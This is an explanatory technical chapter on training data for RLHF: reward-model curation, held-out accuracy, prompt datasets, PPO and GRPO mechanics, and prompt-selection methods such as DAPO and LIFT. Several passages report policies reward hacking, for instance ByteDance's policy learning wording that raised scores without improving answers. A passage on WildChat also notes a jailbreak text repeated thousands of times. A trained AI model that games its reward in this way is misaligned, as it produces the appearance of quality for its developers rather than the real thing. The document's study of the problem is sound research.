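The Bradley-Terry loss treats every label as evidence, so a model can learn very little from a large dataset with many wrong labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). They gathered SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and used 26 million of the pairs to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All eight used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so any improvement had to come from the data or the starting models.

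Curation began with eight rounds of checking on about a million pairs. In each round, people carefully labelled some pairs, and language models labelled others after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The team trained a reward model on the language models' labels and tested it on the human labels. The team then searched for new pairs similar to those the reward model had ranked wrongly or with less certainty. The search returned up to eight similar pairs for each human-labelled pair that the model ranked wrongly. For a pair it ranked correctly, the number fell as the model's probability for the response people preferred rose. A pair like the egg example, with a probability of 0.69, would bring in three.

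The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. One filter kept a pair if its original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data and with either the current best reward model or the language models. This is somewhat circular, since reward models help choose the data for the next reward model. Errors that the models miss could survive every round, a risk that the human labels reduce but don't remove.

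Liu and colleagues compared checked and unchecked data using an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their initial model, which was trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset. With checked pairs, performance kept rising as the dataset grew, and about 290,000 were enough to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

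The team also swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in discarded pairs whose labels the checks had contradicted, and adding these flipped pairs improved the reward model at every stage. For the final 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding flipped pairs from the discarded 14 million raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Because flipping random labels would only produce more random labels, the gain suggests that labels in much of the discarded data were wrong more often than right.

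The quality of the checking mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment, the seed model had an average score of 71.0. Pairs checked by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when people also had notes about the task and what a good answer needed, and 74.2 when they also had search engines, language model assistants and a strict procedure. Each condition used a different sample of pairs, and the samples alone could change scores by up to 0.6 points, so the rise to 71.4 may be noise, but the rise to 74.2 is too large for sampling to explain.

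Most of these results come from the company that built the models, but some outside evidence supports them. Malik and colleagues, who mostly work at the Allen Institute for AI, put the 8-billion-parameter Llama version at the top of their own ranking, with a score of 84.1%.

### What accuracy on held-out pairs measures

The standard test of a reward model is held-out pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs outside its training data in which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%.

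For InstructGPT, OpenAI split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on comparisons from four groups, and tested them on comparisons from the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers whose comparisons were used in training. The small difference suggests that the models learned preferences that the labelers largely shared.

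The labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so an accuracy of 72% is better than it may look. If the labelers are interchangeable, a perfect predictor of the majority view would score between 73% and 84%. It would score 84% if every pair were equally contentious, and 73% if labelers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

High accuracy can also reflect a bias. If annotators tend to choose longer responses, the held-out labels contain the same bias, and a reward model gains accuracy by learning it. RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the responses, is meant to detect such biases. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, one 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% in RM-Bench's easiest style setting and 54.0% in its hardest. The same researchers compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a score on the original RewardBench from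 about 80% to over 90% didn't reliably improve results on newer benchmarks.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score difference. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5, although the two would affect a policy in training very differently. Malik and colleagues test for this with questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct colours. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored only 34.0% on these questions, but 84.4% on safety.

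Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so pair accuracy also doesn't measure how well a reward model compares responses to different prompts. In another experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, a model trained without any information about each prompt's average rating had slightly higher pair accuracy than one trained with it, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when the models had to select the best 30% of responses from all the prompts together, the model trained without that information chose responses that people had rated 0.12 points lower.

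Finally, held-out pairs usually come from the same prompts and response-writing models as the training pairs, but the policy learns to write new kinds of responses during training. A reward model can rank the old responses well and still misjudge the new ones. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark accuracy did little to improve the policy.

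## What does a prompt dataset contain, and how does a policy learn from it?

During reinforcement learning, the prompt dataset supplies requests, the policy writes responses to them, and the reward model scores those responses.

The smallest useful record has just a "prompt" field, like the egg question's. Hugging Face calls this type "prompt-only". Records for an assistant often hold more:

| Part of the record | Example | When it is useful |
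|---|---|---|
| Latest user message | "What if the egg is straight from the fridge?" | Always |
| Earlier turns | The soft-yolk question and the answer "Six minutes" | When the latest message depends on them |
| System message (the developer's standing instructions) | "You help people cook. Answer in one sentence." | When the finished model will work under such instructions |
| Tools | A description of a function that sets a kitchen timer | When the policy may call functions |
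| Domain tag | "cooking" | When the team wants to count or balance topics |

The policy receives everything here except the domain tag, which teams add for their own use. The earlier answer, "Six minutes", is only context. The policy doesn't learn to imitate it, because the training update covers only the tokens of the new response.

Some prompts are much longer than others because they include earlier turns of a conversation or pasted documents. Half of InstructGPT's PPO prompts had 62 tokens or fewer, but the average was 166. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the median was 18 tokens for open questions, 240 for chats and 284 for summary requests.

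### Where prompts come from

OpenAI could take InstructGPT's PPO prompts from its own customers, but few research groups have that much traffic. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected prompts for public use by offering two free chatbots on Hugging Face's website, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to have their data collected and shared. In just over a year, this produced 1,039,785 published conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

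A conversation can give several prompts, because a policy could answer each user message, with everything before it as context. WildChat could supply up to 2.6 million prompts once the chatbot's final replies are removed.

Other public collections get their prompts from paid or volunteer writers, or from language models. Zhao and colleagues compared several of them:

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Conversations | Average user message | User messages flagged as toxic |
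|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | A language model | 52,002 | 20 tokens | 0.01% |
| Dolly | Experts | 15,011 | 110 tokens | 0.00% |
| Open Assistant | A crowd of contributors | 46,283 | 33 tokens | 0.53% |
| WildChat | Chatbot users | 1,039,785 | 296 tokens | 6.05% |

Real users write longer and ruder prompts than people or models composing examples do. Their prompts are therefore better for training a public chatbot, which will receive the same kinds of requests.

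WildChat still isn't a fair sample of what people ask chatbots. About 62% of the conversations in a sample were requests for creative writing or help with writing, and only 6% were about maths. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free, anonymous access may have attracted people who wanted to test the chatbot's limits with explicit requests. One popular text for getting around the chatbot's restrictions appears 3,903 times, from 211 users, so training a policy on the raw logs would repeat that text thousands of times. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in WildChat's 4.8-million-conversation version, and its analysis leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of this "non-conversational activity".

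People who gave consent still typed things they might regret publishing. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers from WildChat in ten or more languages, and they replaced IP addresses with codes. *Trust No Bot* (2024) still documents deeply personal disclosures in the dataset. WildChat's maintainers took steps to remove more personal information after researchers reported it, and according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), the latest version leaves out some users who asked for removal. The policy doesn't imitate its prompts, but privacy filtering still matters because responses often repeat names and details from them.

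Teams can also reuse prompts from data they already have. Ivison and colleagues took the prompts for most of their PPO experiments from UltraFeedback and ignored its responses. DeepSeek took about 144,000 maths questions from its SFT data for *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO.

### One training step

Treating each response as a whole, the training loop looks roughly like this:

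```python
for prompts in batches(prompt_dataset):
    responses = policy.generate(prompts)
    scores = reward_model(prompts, responses)
    rewards = scores - beta * log_ratio(policy, reference, prompts, responses)
    advantages = rewards - baseline(prompts)
    policy.update(prompts, responses, advantages)
```

For InstructGPT, OpenAI drew 512 prompts at a time, and the policy wrote one response to each. The policy sampled each token from its own probabilities, so the same prompt could lead to different responses. The reward model then scored the finished responses, and the code subtracted the KL penalty.

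A response's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. The update makes the response's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive, meaning the response did better than usual, and less probable if it is negative.

This is close to what happens in SFT. If $y^*$ is a demonstration from the SFT dataset, $y$ is a response the policy has just written and $A$ is its advantage, the two kinds of training move the weights in these directions:

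$$\text{SFT:}\;\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{RL:}\;\; A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

With an advantage of 1, the policy trains on its own response as if it were a human-written demonstration. An advantage of −1 reverses the update, moving the policy away from that response by the same amount. The prompt dataset doesn't need to contain responses because the policy generates them and the reward determines how strongly to reinforce each one.

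OpenAI split each batch of responses into eight smaller ones, updated the policy once on each, and then drew new prompts. By the second update, the policy differed slightly from the version that wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO both correct for this by comparing each token's new probability with its probability when it was written. They also limit the change. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, a token in a good response has no further effect once the policy makes it 20% more probable than when it was written.

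### What the objective rewards

These steps try to maximize the same objective as before. With the KL penalty written out for each response, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\pi,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[R_\psi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm compares the response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, so the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times that divergence. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

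The prompt dataset supplies the prompt $x$. The preference data affects training through the reward model $R_\psi$, and the SFT data affects it through the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The policy being trained generates the response $y$, which is not taken from any of these datasets.

OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02 for InstructGPT. Suppose the policy answers the egg question in 15 tokens, each twice as probable as it would be under the reference model. The log-ratio is 15 × log 2 = 10.4, and the penalty is 0.21, so a score of 1.2 becomes a reward of 0.99. In a 300-token answer with the same ratio per token, the penalty would be 4.2, which is more than the score. The policy can change a few words a lot, or many words slightly, and incur only a small penalty, but large changes throughout a long answer increase the reward only if they raise the score substantially.

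PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO usually follows *DeepSeekMath* in adding it directly to the loss, which keeps it out of the advantages. Some recent versions of GRPO for maths have no penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. In both cases a program checks the answers, so there is no learned reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit.

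### Four answers to one question

GRPO gets its baseline by having the policy answer the same prompt several times. If $G$ responses have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the egg question, and the reward model gives them these scores:

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
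|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes in boiling water, then hold it under the cold tap." | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.41 |
| "About six minutes." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Six or seven minutes." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Until it is ready." | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125} = 0.354$, so the best response gets an advantage of 0.5 / 0.354 = 1.41. Some code divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, which would give advantages of ±1.22. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training raises the probability of the whole first answer, including any words that did not affect the score.

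"About six minutes" is a correct answer, but it has no effect here because its reward equals the group average. Its advantage would be positive if the other answers were worse, and negative if they were all as good as the first.

If all four rewards are equal, each one minus the mean is zero, and so is their standard deviation. In practice the code adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, so every advantage is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from the rewards, even if all four responses are excellent or all are terrible. The prompt causes no update unless the loss includes a KL term, which can still pull the policy back towards the reference model.

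### Removing the level of the scores

Preference pairs leave the overall level of a prompt's scores undetermined, and GRPO's subtraction removes that level exactly. An offset $C(x)$ that depends only on the prompt shifts every reward and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels:

$$\big(r_i + C(x)\big) - \mathrm{mean}\big(r_1 + C(x), \dots, r_G + C(x)\big) = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

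*DeepSeekMath* makes the same connection: advantages within a group suit a reward model that has learned from comparisons between responses to the same question.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same advantages as those in the table, although the gaps are 25 times smaller and may be mostly noise in the reward model. Lambert notes that the division gives extra weight to questions on which the responses barely differ. Some researchers have proposed dropping it, but that gives less weight to hard questions where only a few responses are correct, and those responses may be valuable to learn from.

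PPO removes the level $C(x)$ by subtracting a value model's prediction from the reward. The value model takes the prompt and the part of the response written so far, and predicts the reward the policy will eventually get. Before the first token, the best prediction is the policy's average reward on that prompt. This average includes $C(x)$, so subtracting a good value model's prediction removes it. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's value model with the weights of the reward model, which already reflected these levels.

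The two heron limericks that scored 5.0 and 4.1 show what happens when the prediction is off. If the value model predicts 4.5, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.4, and training favours the better limerick. If it predicts 2.0, the advantages are +3.0 and +2.1, and both limericks become more probable. A wrong prediction for a prompt doesn't change the average direction of training, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1. For any baseline $b(x)$,

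$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A bad baseline makes individual updates much noisier because the policy writes only one or two responses per prompt, too few for the baseline's effect to average out.

The choice between the two methods depends mostly on how much memory and computation each needs. A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the reward model scores only the finished response. Instead of training a value model, GRPO generates more responses, 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek also used GRPO for a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

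### Accurate rewards that barely differ

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use in training if its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the RLHF objective and tests it in experiments. The paper's central quantity is reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among responses the policy is likely to write to a given prompt.

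One of their theorems puts a lower limit on how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This limit scales as the variance, averaged over the prompts in the training set, to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Another theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every possible response, shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model works by giving a very high score to one good response, even though it ranks nearly all the others wrongly.

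For the experiments, the team used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, varying how many of the pairs contained responses from the policy itself. They also made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing the order. These are four of the six, with ArmoRM for comparison:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
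|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each reward model and used ArmoRM to measure its progress. The perfectly accurate model with small gaps produced much slower progress than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the trained reward models even produced more progress than training on ArmoRM's own scores, although ArmoRM also measured that progress.

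After one epoch, the improvement in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean accuracy is harmful, since it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training goes on. When Razin and colleagues trained a policy for long enough with an imperfect reward model, its ArmoRM score stopped rising sooner than when they trained with ArmoRM's own rewards, and sometimes fell. The policy had begun to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance had the lowest accuracy on RewardBench, at 65.4. Policies trained with that model made the largest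 gains on its scores, but those gains didn't carry over to their ArmoRM scores.

GRPO complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small reward gaps. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO in practice, but their proofs concern the plain objective, which has no such division. Magnifying a gap of 0.02 helps only if the gap reflects a real difference in quality, because GRPO also magnifies errors in the reward model.

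Reward variance depends on the prompt and the policy as well as the reward model. In the same experiments, the best reward model for one starting policy was not always the best for another. A prompt can have high reward variance early in training and almost none later, once the policy answers it well every time.

### Using a prompt more than once

InstructGPT's policy answered each of its PPO prompts about eight times. The reward model would have overfit if it had repeated its own training data that often. The SFT models also began to overfit after one epoch, getting worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, but OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs because the reward scores and human ratings of their responses kept improving.

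Repeating a prompt has a different effect in reinforcement learning than in SFT, because the dataset doesn't contain a target response. An SFT model sees the same demonstration each time and can memorise it. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a new response on each visit, and it has changed since the last one. On the first visit to the egg question, it might write "Until it is ready" and learn to avoid that. On the fifth, it might learn that mentioning the cold tap raises the score. Eight visits produce eight new responses, which must be generated and scored but need no further human work. GRPO collects many responses on a single visit. With 64 per question, one pass through *DeepSeekMath*'s 144,000 questions would produce about 9.2 million responses.

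A policy could still learn habits that work only on its training prompts, but Razin and colleagues' main experiments showed little sign of this. After six epochs, average rewards were almost the same on the training prompts and UltraFeedback's test prompts. Six epochs is a short run, though, and a small set of very similar prompts would be riskier than UltraFeedback's varied ones.

Extra passes over the prompts eventually bring less benefit. If the policy settles on one way of answering a prompt, its responses get similar scores and the advantages shrink towards zero. Every pass also gives the policy more chances to find responses that the reward model overrates. New prompts can restore some variety, but the same reward model scores the responses, so its mistakes remain.

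## Which prompts are worth training on?

Adding more prompts does not always improve a policy, even though prompts are easy to collect because they need no labels. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the technology company ByteDance that added five million prompts, mostly from open sources, to an original set of one million. A model trained on all six million scored 37.7 on internal tests, the same as a model trained on the original million.

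### Five million prompts that didn't help

For some tasks, such as code, programs checked the responses and assigned the rewards. For the rest, a model compared the policy's response with a reference response and gave a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, it was the best of several responses from the SFT model, as chosen by a Bradley-Terry reward model.

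About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which should mean that the policy's response was better than the reference. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that many were worse. The policy had learned wording that raised the score without improving the answer, and this problem tended to be worse at higher scores. Many of the new prompts were therefore training the policy to exploit the reward model.

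The team's remedy, Pre-PPO, kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, about half a million, and added them to the original million. Ranking prompts by reward is usually risky because preference pairs don't set a common baseline for scores across prompts. Here each score compares an answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, which gives different prompts a common midpoint. The team also normalized the scores within each subject before selecting. A low score suggests that the policy can still improve on the prompt and isn't yet exploiting the reward, although the prompt could also just be unclear.

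The second change was to train the policy on code alone at first, then gradually add maths, and finally use the full mixture. Code and maths rewards are harder to exploit. In the team's runs, test scores on tasks with checking programs rose throughout training. Scores on tasks with known answers rose until about step 2,800, and scores on tasks where the reference was the SFT model's best attempt rose until about step 2,100.

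The two changes together beat training on the original million prompts at both model sizes:

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Original million | Selected prompts, code and maths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test, first version | 25 billion | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Internal test, first version | 150 billion | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Internal test, harder version | 25 billion | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Internal test, harder version | 150 billion | 34.0 | 35.4 |
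| Human evaluation | 150 billion | 64.4 | 67.6 |

The improvement in human evaluation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), though science and maths were the only individual skills that improved significantly. The internal gains are small, and the team used the first version of the test to choose which checkpoint of each model to report.

Most of the gain came from selection. For the larger model on the harder test, selection alone raised the score from 34.0 to 35.1, and changing the order added another 0.3. The new order helped more in the subjects that came first, adding 1.2 points in coding and 1.1 in science and maths, but it lowered the score on unfamiliar kinds of task by 0.8.

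Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the model worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't separate quantity from quality, because a larger share contains both more prompts and higher-scoring ones. A run with a random 10% of the new prompts would help, but the ablation doesn't include one. In another of their tests, putting the discarded maths and logic prompts back helped slightly, so the damage probably came from the creative writing and role-play prompts, which had the weakest references.

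### Seed1.5-VL's prompt pipeline

Another ByteDance team filtered prompts by the spread of their rewards when preparing RLHF data for Seed1.5-VL, a model that reads images as well as text (*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The prompts came from the preference dataset, because the team had noticed that coverage of different kinds of request strongly affected the results. Some abilities were heavily over-represented, so a tagging model labelled each prompt with the ability it required, and the team sampled from each group to balance the mix. Strong in-house models then wrote several responses to each prompt, and the latest reward model scored them. The team dropped a prompt if the highest score was barely above the average.

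This test can separate prompts that a filter on variance would treat the same. Suppose four responses to the egg question score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and four responses to a question about rice score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Both sets have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.03. The best egg answer is 0.3 above average, while the best rice answers are only 0.1 above, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep the egg question and drop the rice question. The test favours prompts where some response is unusually good, because the policy then has something to move towards, which one unusually bad response doesn't provide.

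In the last step, early in RL training, the team sampled a prompt less often if its reward and its KL divergence from the reference model both rose quickly, which they took as a sign that the prompt was easy. The same pattern could also mean that the policy had found a way to exploit the reward model, and sampling the prompt less often would also help in that case.

Seed1.5-VL's filter could keep a prompt that Pre-PPO would be more likely to discard. If the reward model mistakenly gives one of four responses a high score, the gap between the best and average scores widens, so the filter keeps the prompt. The Seed1.5-VL report doesn't measure what each step of the pipeline contributed, so it offers no evidence about which rule is better.

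### Too easy and too hard

Difficulty is simpler to define when a program marks each response right or wrong. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a question correctly. The variance of the reward is then $p(1-p)$, and the chance that all $G$ responses in a group get the same mark is

$$P(\text{all the same}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

GRPO learns nothing from such a group, so this is also the chance of wasting it:

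| Chance of a correct answer | Reward variance | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 43% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 92% | 85% |

As the policy improves, more of its prompts move towards the bottom of the table, and fewer prompts in each batch still have an effect. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling to fix this. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the code discards any prompt whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. It keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of 512 useful ones.

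Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain among the five changes that together raised ordinary GRPO's score from 30 to 50. But dynamic sampling was added last, on top of the other four changes, so the 8-point gain might not appear without them.

Filtering out useless groups means generating more responses to fill each batch. If 40% of groups are useless, a batch takes about 853 prompts and 13,650 responses instead of 512 and 8,192. *DAPO* argues that this needn't slow training much, because generation time usually depends on a few very long responses anyway. Its own run reached the same accuracy sooner with the filter than without it.

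Other experiments found less benefit. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75 and required considerably more computation per step. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports that plain GRPO beat GRPO with this filter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so its larger experiments omitted the filter. *Prompt replay* (2026), which reuses prompts that recently gave mixed results, reduced the number of wasted groups and learned faster at first, but only matched its baseline by the end. Filtering seems to save updates more reliably than it improves the final model.

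The filter can also remove prompts the policy needs. If the policy answers a question correctly 1% of the time, a group of 16 responses will include a correct answer only about 15% of the time, so the filter usually removes the question. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this confines training to questions of middling difficulty, and instead generates more responses for harder prompts. With 64 responses, the same question would produce at least one correct answer 47% of the time. *ReNCE* (2026) also favours harder questions. It keeps a prompt only if at least half the responses are wrong, which worked better with its training method than removing only prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong.

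### What it costs to find useful prompts

Generating responses took about 95% of the training time in the set-up of *Selective Rollout* (2026), so several methods try to identify wasted groups before the policy has finished writing them. GRESO and MoPPS, both from earlier work, use each prompt's past results. The method in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), called DEPO, trains a small language model to predict difficulty. Pilot-Commit, from *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), has the policy write a few responses first and completes the group only if they look promising. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, compares many such methods by the signal they use and its cost. These are the main options:

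| Method | When it rejects a prompt | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | After the whole group is finished | Every response in the rejected groups |
| Selective Rollout | Partway through the group | The unfinished responses |
| Pilot-Commit | After a few responses | Those few responses |
| GRESO | Before generation, from past rewards | Almost no computing, but earlier responses to the same prompt |
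| MoPPS | Before generation, from an estimated success rate | Light updates to the estimate, plus earlier responses |
| DEPO | Before generation, from a prediction | Running and updating the small model, after 100 steps of warm-up |

Methods that rely on past results can't help at the start of training, when there are none. *ThinkPrior* (2026) points out that generating the first responses also uses compute, and tries to estimate each prompt's difficulty before the policy has written anything.

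Filtering once before training would take less compute than any of these, but the set of useful prompts changes during training. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tracked this change in models learning to call software functions. Some prompts gave mixed results early on and uniform results later, while others did the reverse, so a list made at the start became unreliable. Pre-PPO and most of Seed1.5-VL's pipeline have the same weakness.

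### Choosing prompts from the start of one response

A newer method accepts that risk in return for a very low cost. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, choose prompts without any training, rewards or correct answers. Their method, LIFT, has the starting model write the first few hundred tokens of one response to each prompt, taking the most probable token every time. It then compares how probable those tokens are with the question and with the question removed:

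$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid \varnothing,\, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $K$ is the number of tokens used and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. A response beginning "Six minutes in boiling water" would score highly, because those words are improbable without a question about eggs. "Sure, I can help with that" would score close to zero. LIFT keeps the prompts with the highest scores.

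The researchers tested it on maths problems with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks:

| Model and pool of problems | Prompts chosen | Random choice | LIFT | Whole pool | Whole pool with GRESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 350 from MATH-500 | 7 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Same | 14 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1,389 from LIMR | 28 | 39.2 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
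| Same | 56 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1,389 from LIMR | 28 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Same | 56 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 57.2 |

Scoring a pool took between 0.13 and 1.10 million tokens. SHIFT, an earlier method that needs a complete response to each prompt, used 3.3 to 9.1 times as many and gave similar accuracy.

Qwen2.5-Math averaged 19.9 before training, so seven randomly chosen problems produced most of the improvement that all 350 did. LIFT scored between 0.7 points lower and 1.3 points higher than random choice, and the difference was often within the variation between training runs. Such short training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, in which case the exact choice of problems wouldn't matter much.

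LIFT also tends to pick hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math failed all 16 attempts at 16 of the 56 problems LIFT chose for it from LIMR. Each of those prompts has no effect under GRPO until the policy solves it at least once. GRESO, which uses the whole pool but skips prompts it predicts will have no effect, beat LIFT in five of the six comparisons, though it doesn't reduce the work of collecting prompts or correct answers.

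### Do the filters work with learned rewards?

DAPO and LIFT, like much of the work around them, were developed on maths problems with checked answers, so the results may not carry over to a reward model trained on preference pairs. A checker often gives a whole group the same reward, but a learned model's scores are rarely identical, so a filter needs a threshold. A small gap between scores may be noise, and a large one may come from a response that exploits the reward model. Razin and colleagues' tests showed that a reward model can have high variance but low accuracy.

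*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tested variance filtering on tasks without a checker. Its reward depended on how probable the policy's reasoning made a reference answer, so it did not come from a preference-trained model either. On revising paragraphs, the trained model beat the starting model 57.8% of the time without filtering, 58.6% with a simple variance filter, and 59.8% with one that used only the most informative tokens. On medical questions, the figures were 54.2%, 55.2% and 55.7%. Both filters raised the win rate on both tasks, but by much less than DAPO's 8 points.

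With a preference-trained reward model, where the scores fall in its range may also matter. According to *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024), such a model is more reliable on responses it scores very high or very low than on those in between, so the paper's method filters out responses with less reliable scores. This is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's experience, in which the worst cases of exploitation received the highest scores. The two teams used different reward models and tasks, so it would help a team choosing a filter to read some high-scoring responses first, as ByteDance did.

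### Prompts for one skill

An older experiment used learned reward models throughout and varied the subject of the prompts. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues tried to improve a 13-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. They ran PPO with questions from GSM8K's training set, maths prompts from other datasets, or 20,000 random prompts from UltraFeedback.

The GSM8K questions worked best with large reward models. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, training on these targeted questions raised the score from 46% to as much as 62%. Training on UltraFeedback's full set of 60,908 more general prompts had reached 58% at best, about 4 points lower. Training on the GSM8K questions required no new preference labels.

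The same approach didn't improve the model overall. The researchers mixed maths and coding prompts into UltraFeedback, keeping the total at 60,908 prompts, and tested the mixture with four reward models. The average over all 11 benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each reward model, and maths and coding scores didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that UltraFeedback already contained a good range of maths and coding prompts, so adding more mainly reduced training on other tasks. On a newer model based on Llama 3, the average dropped from 65.8 to 58.9 with the mixture, but such a large drop may reflect a training run that went wrong.

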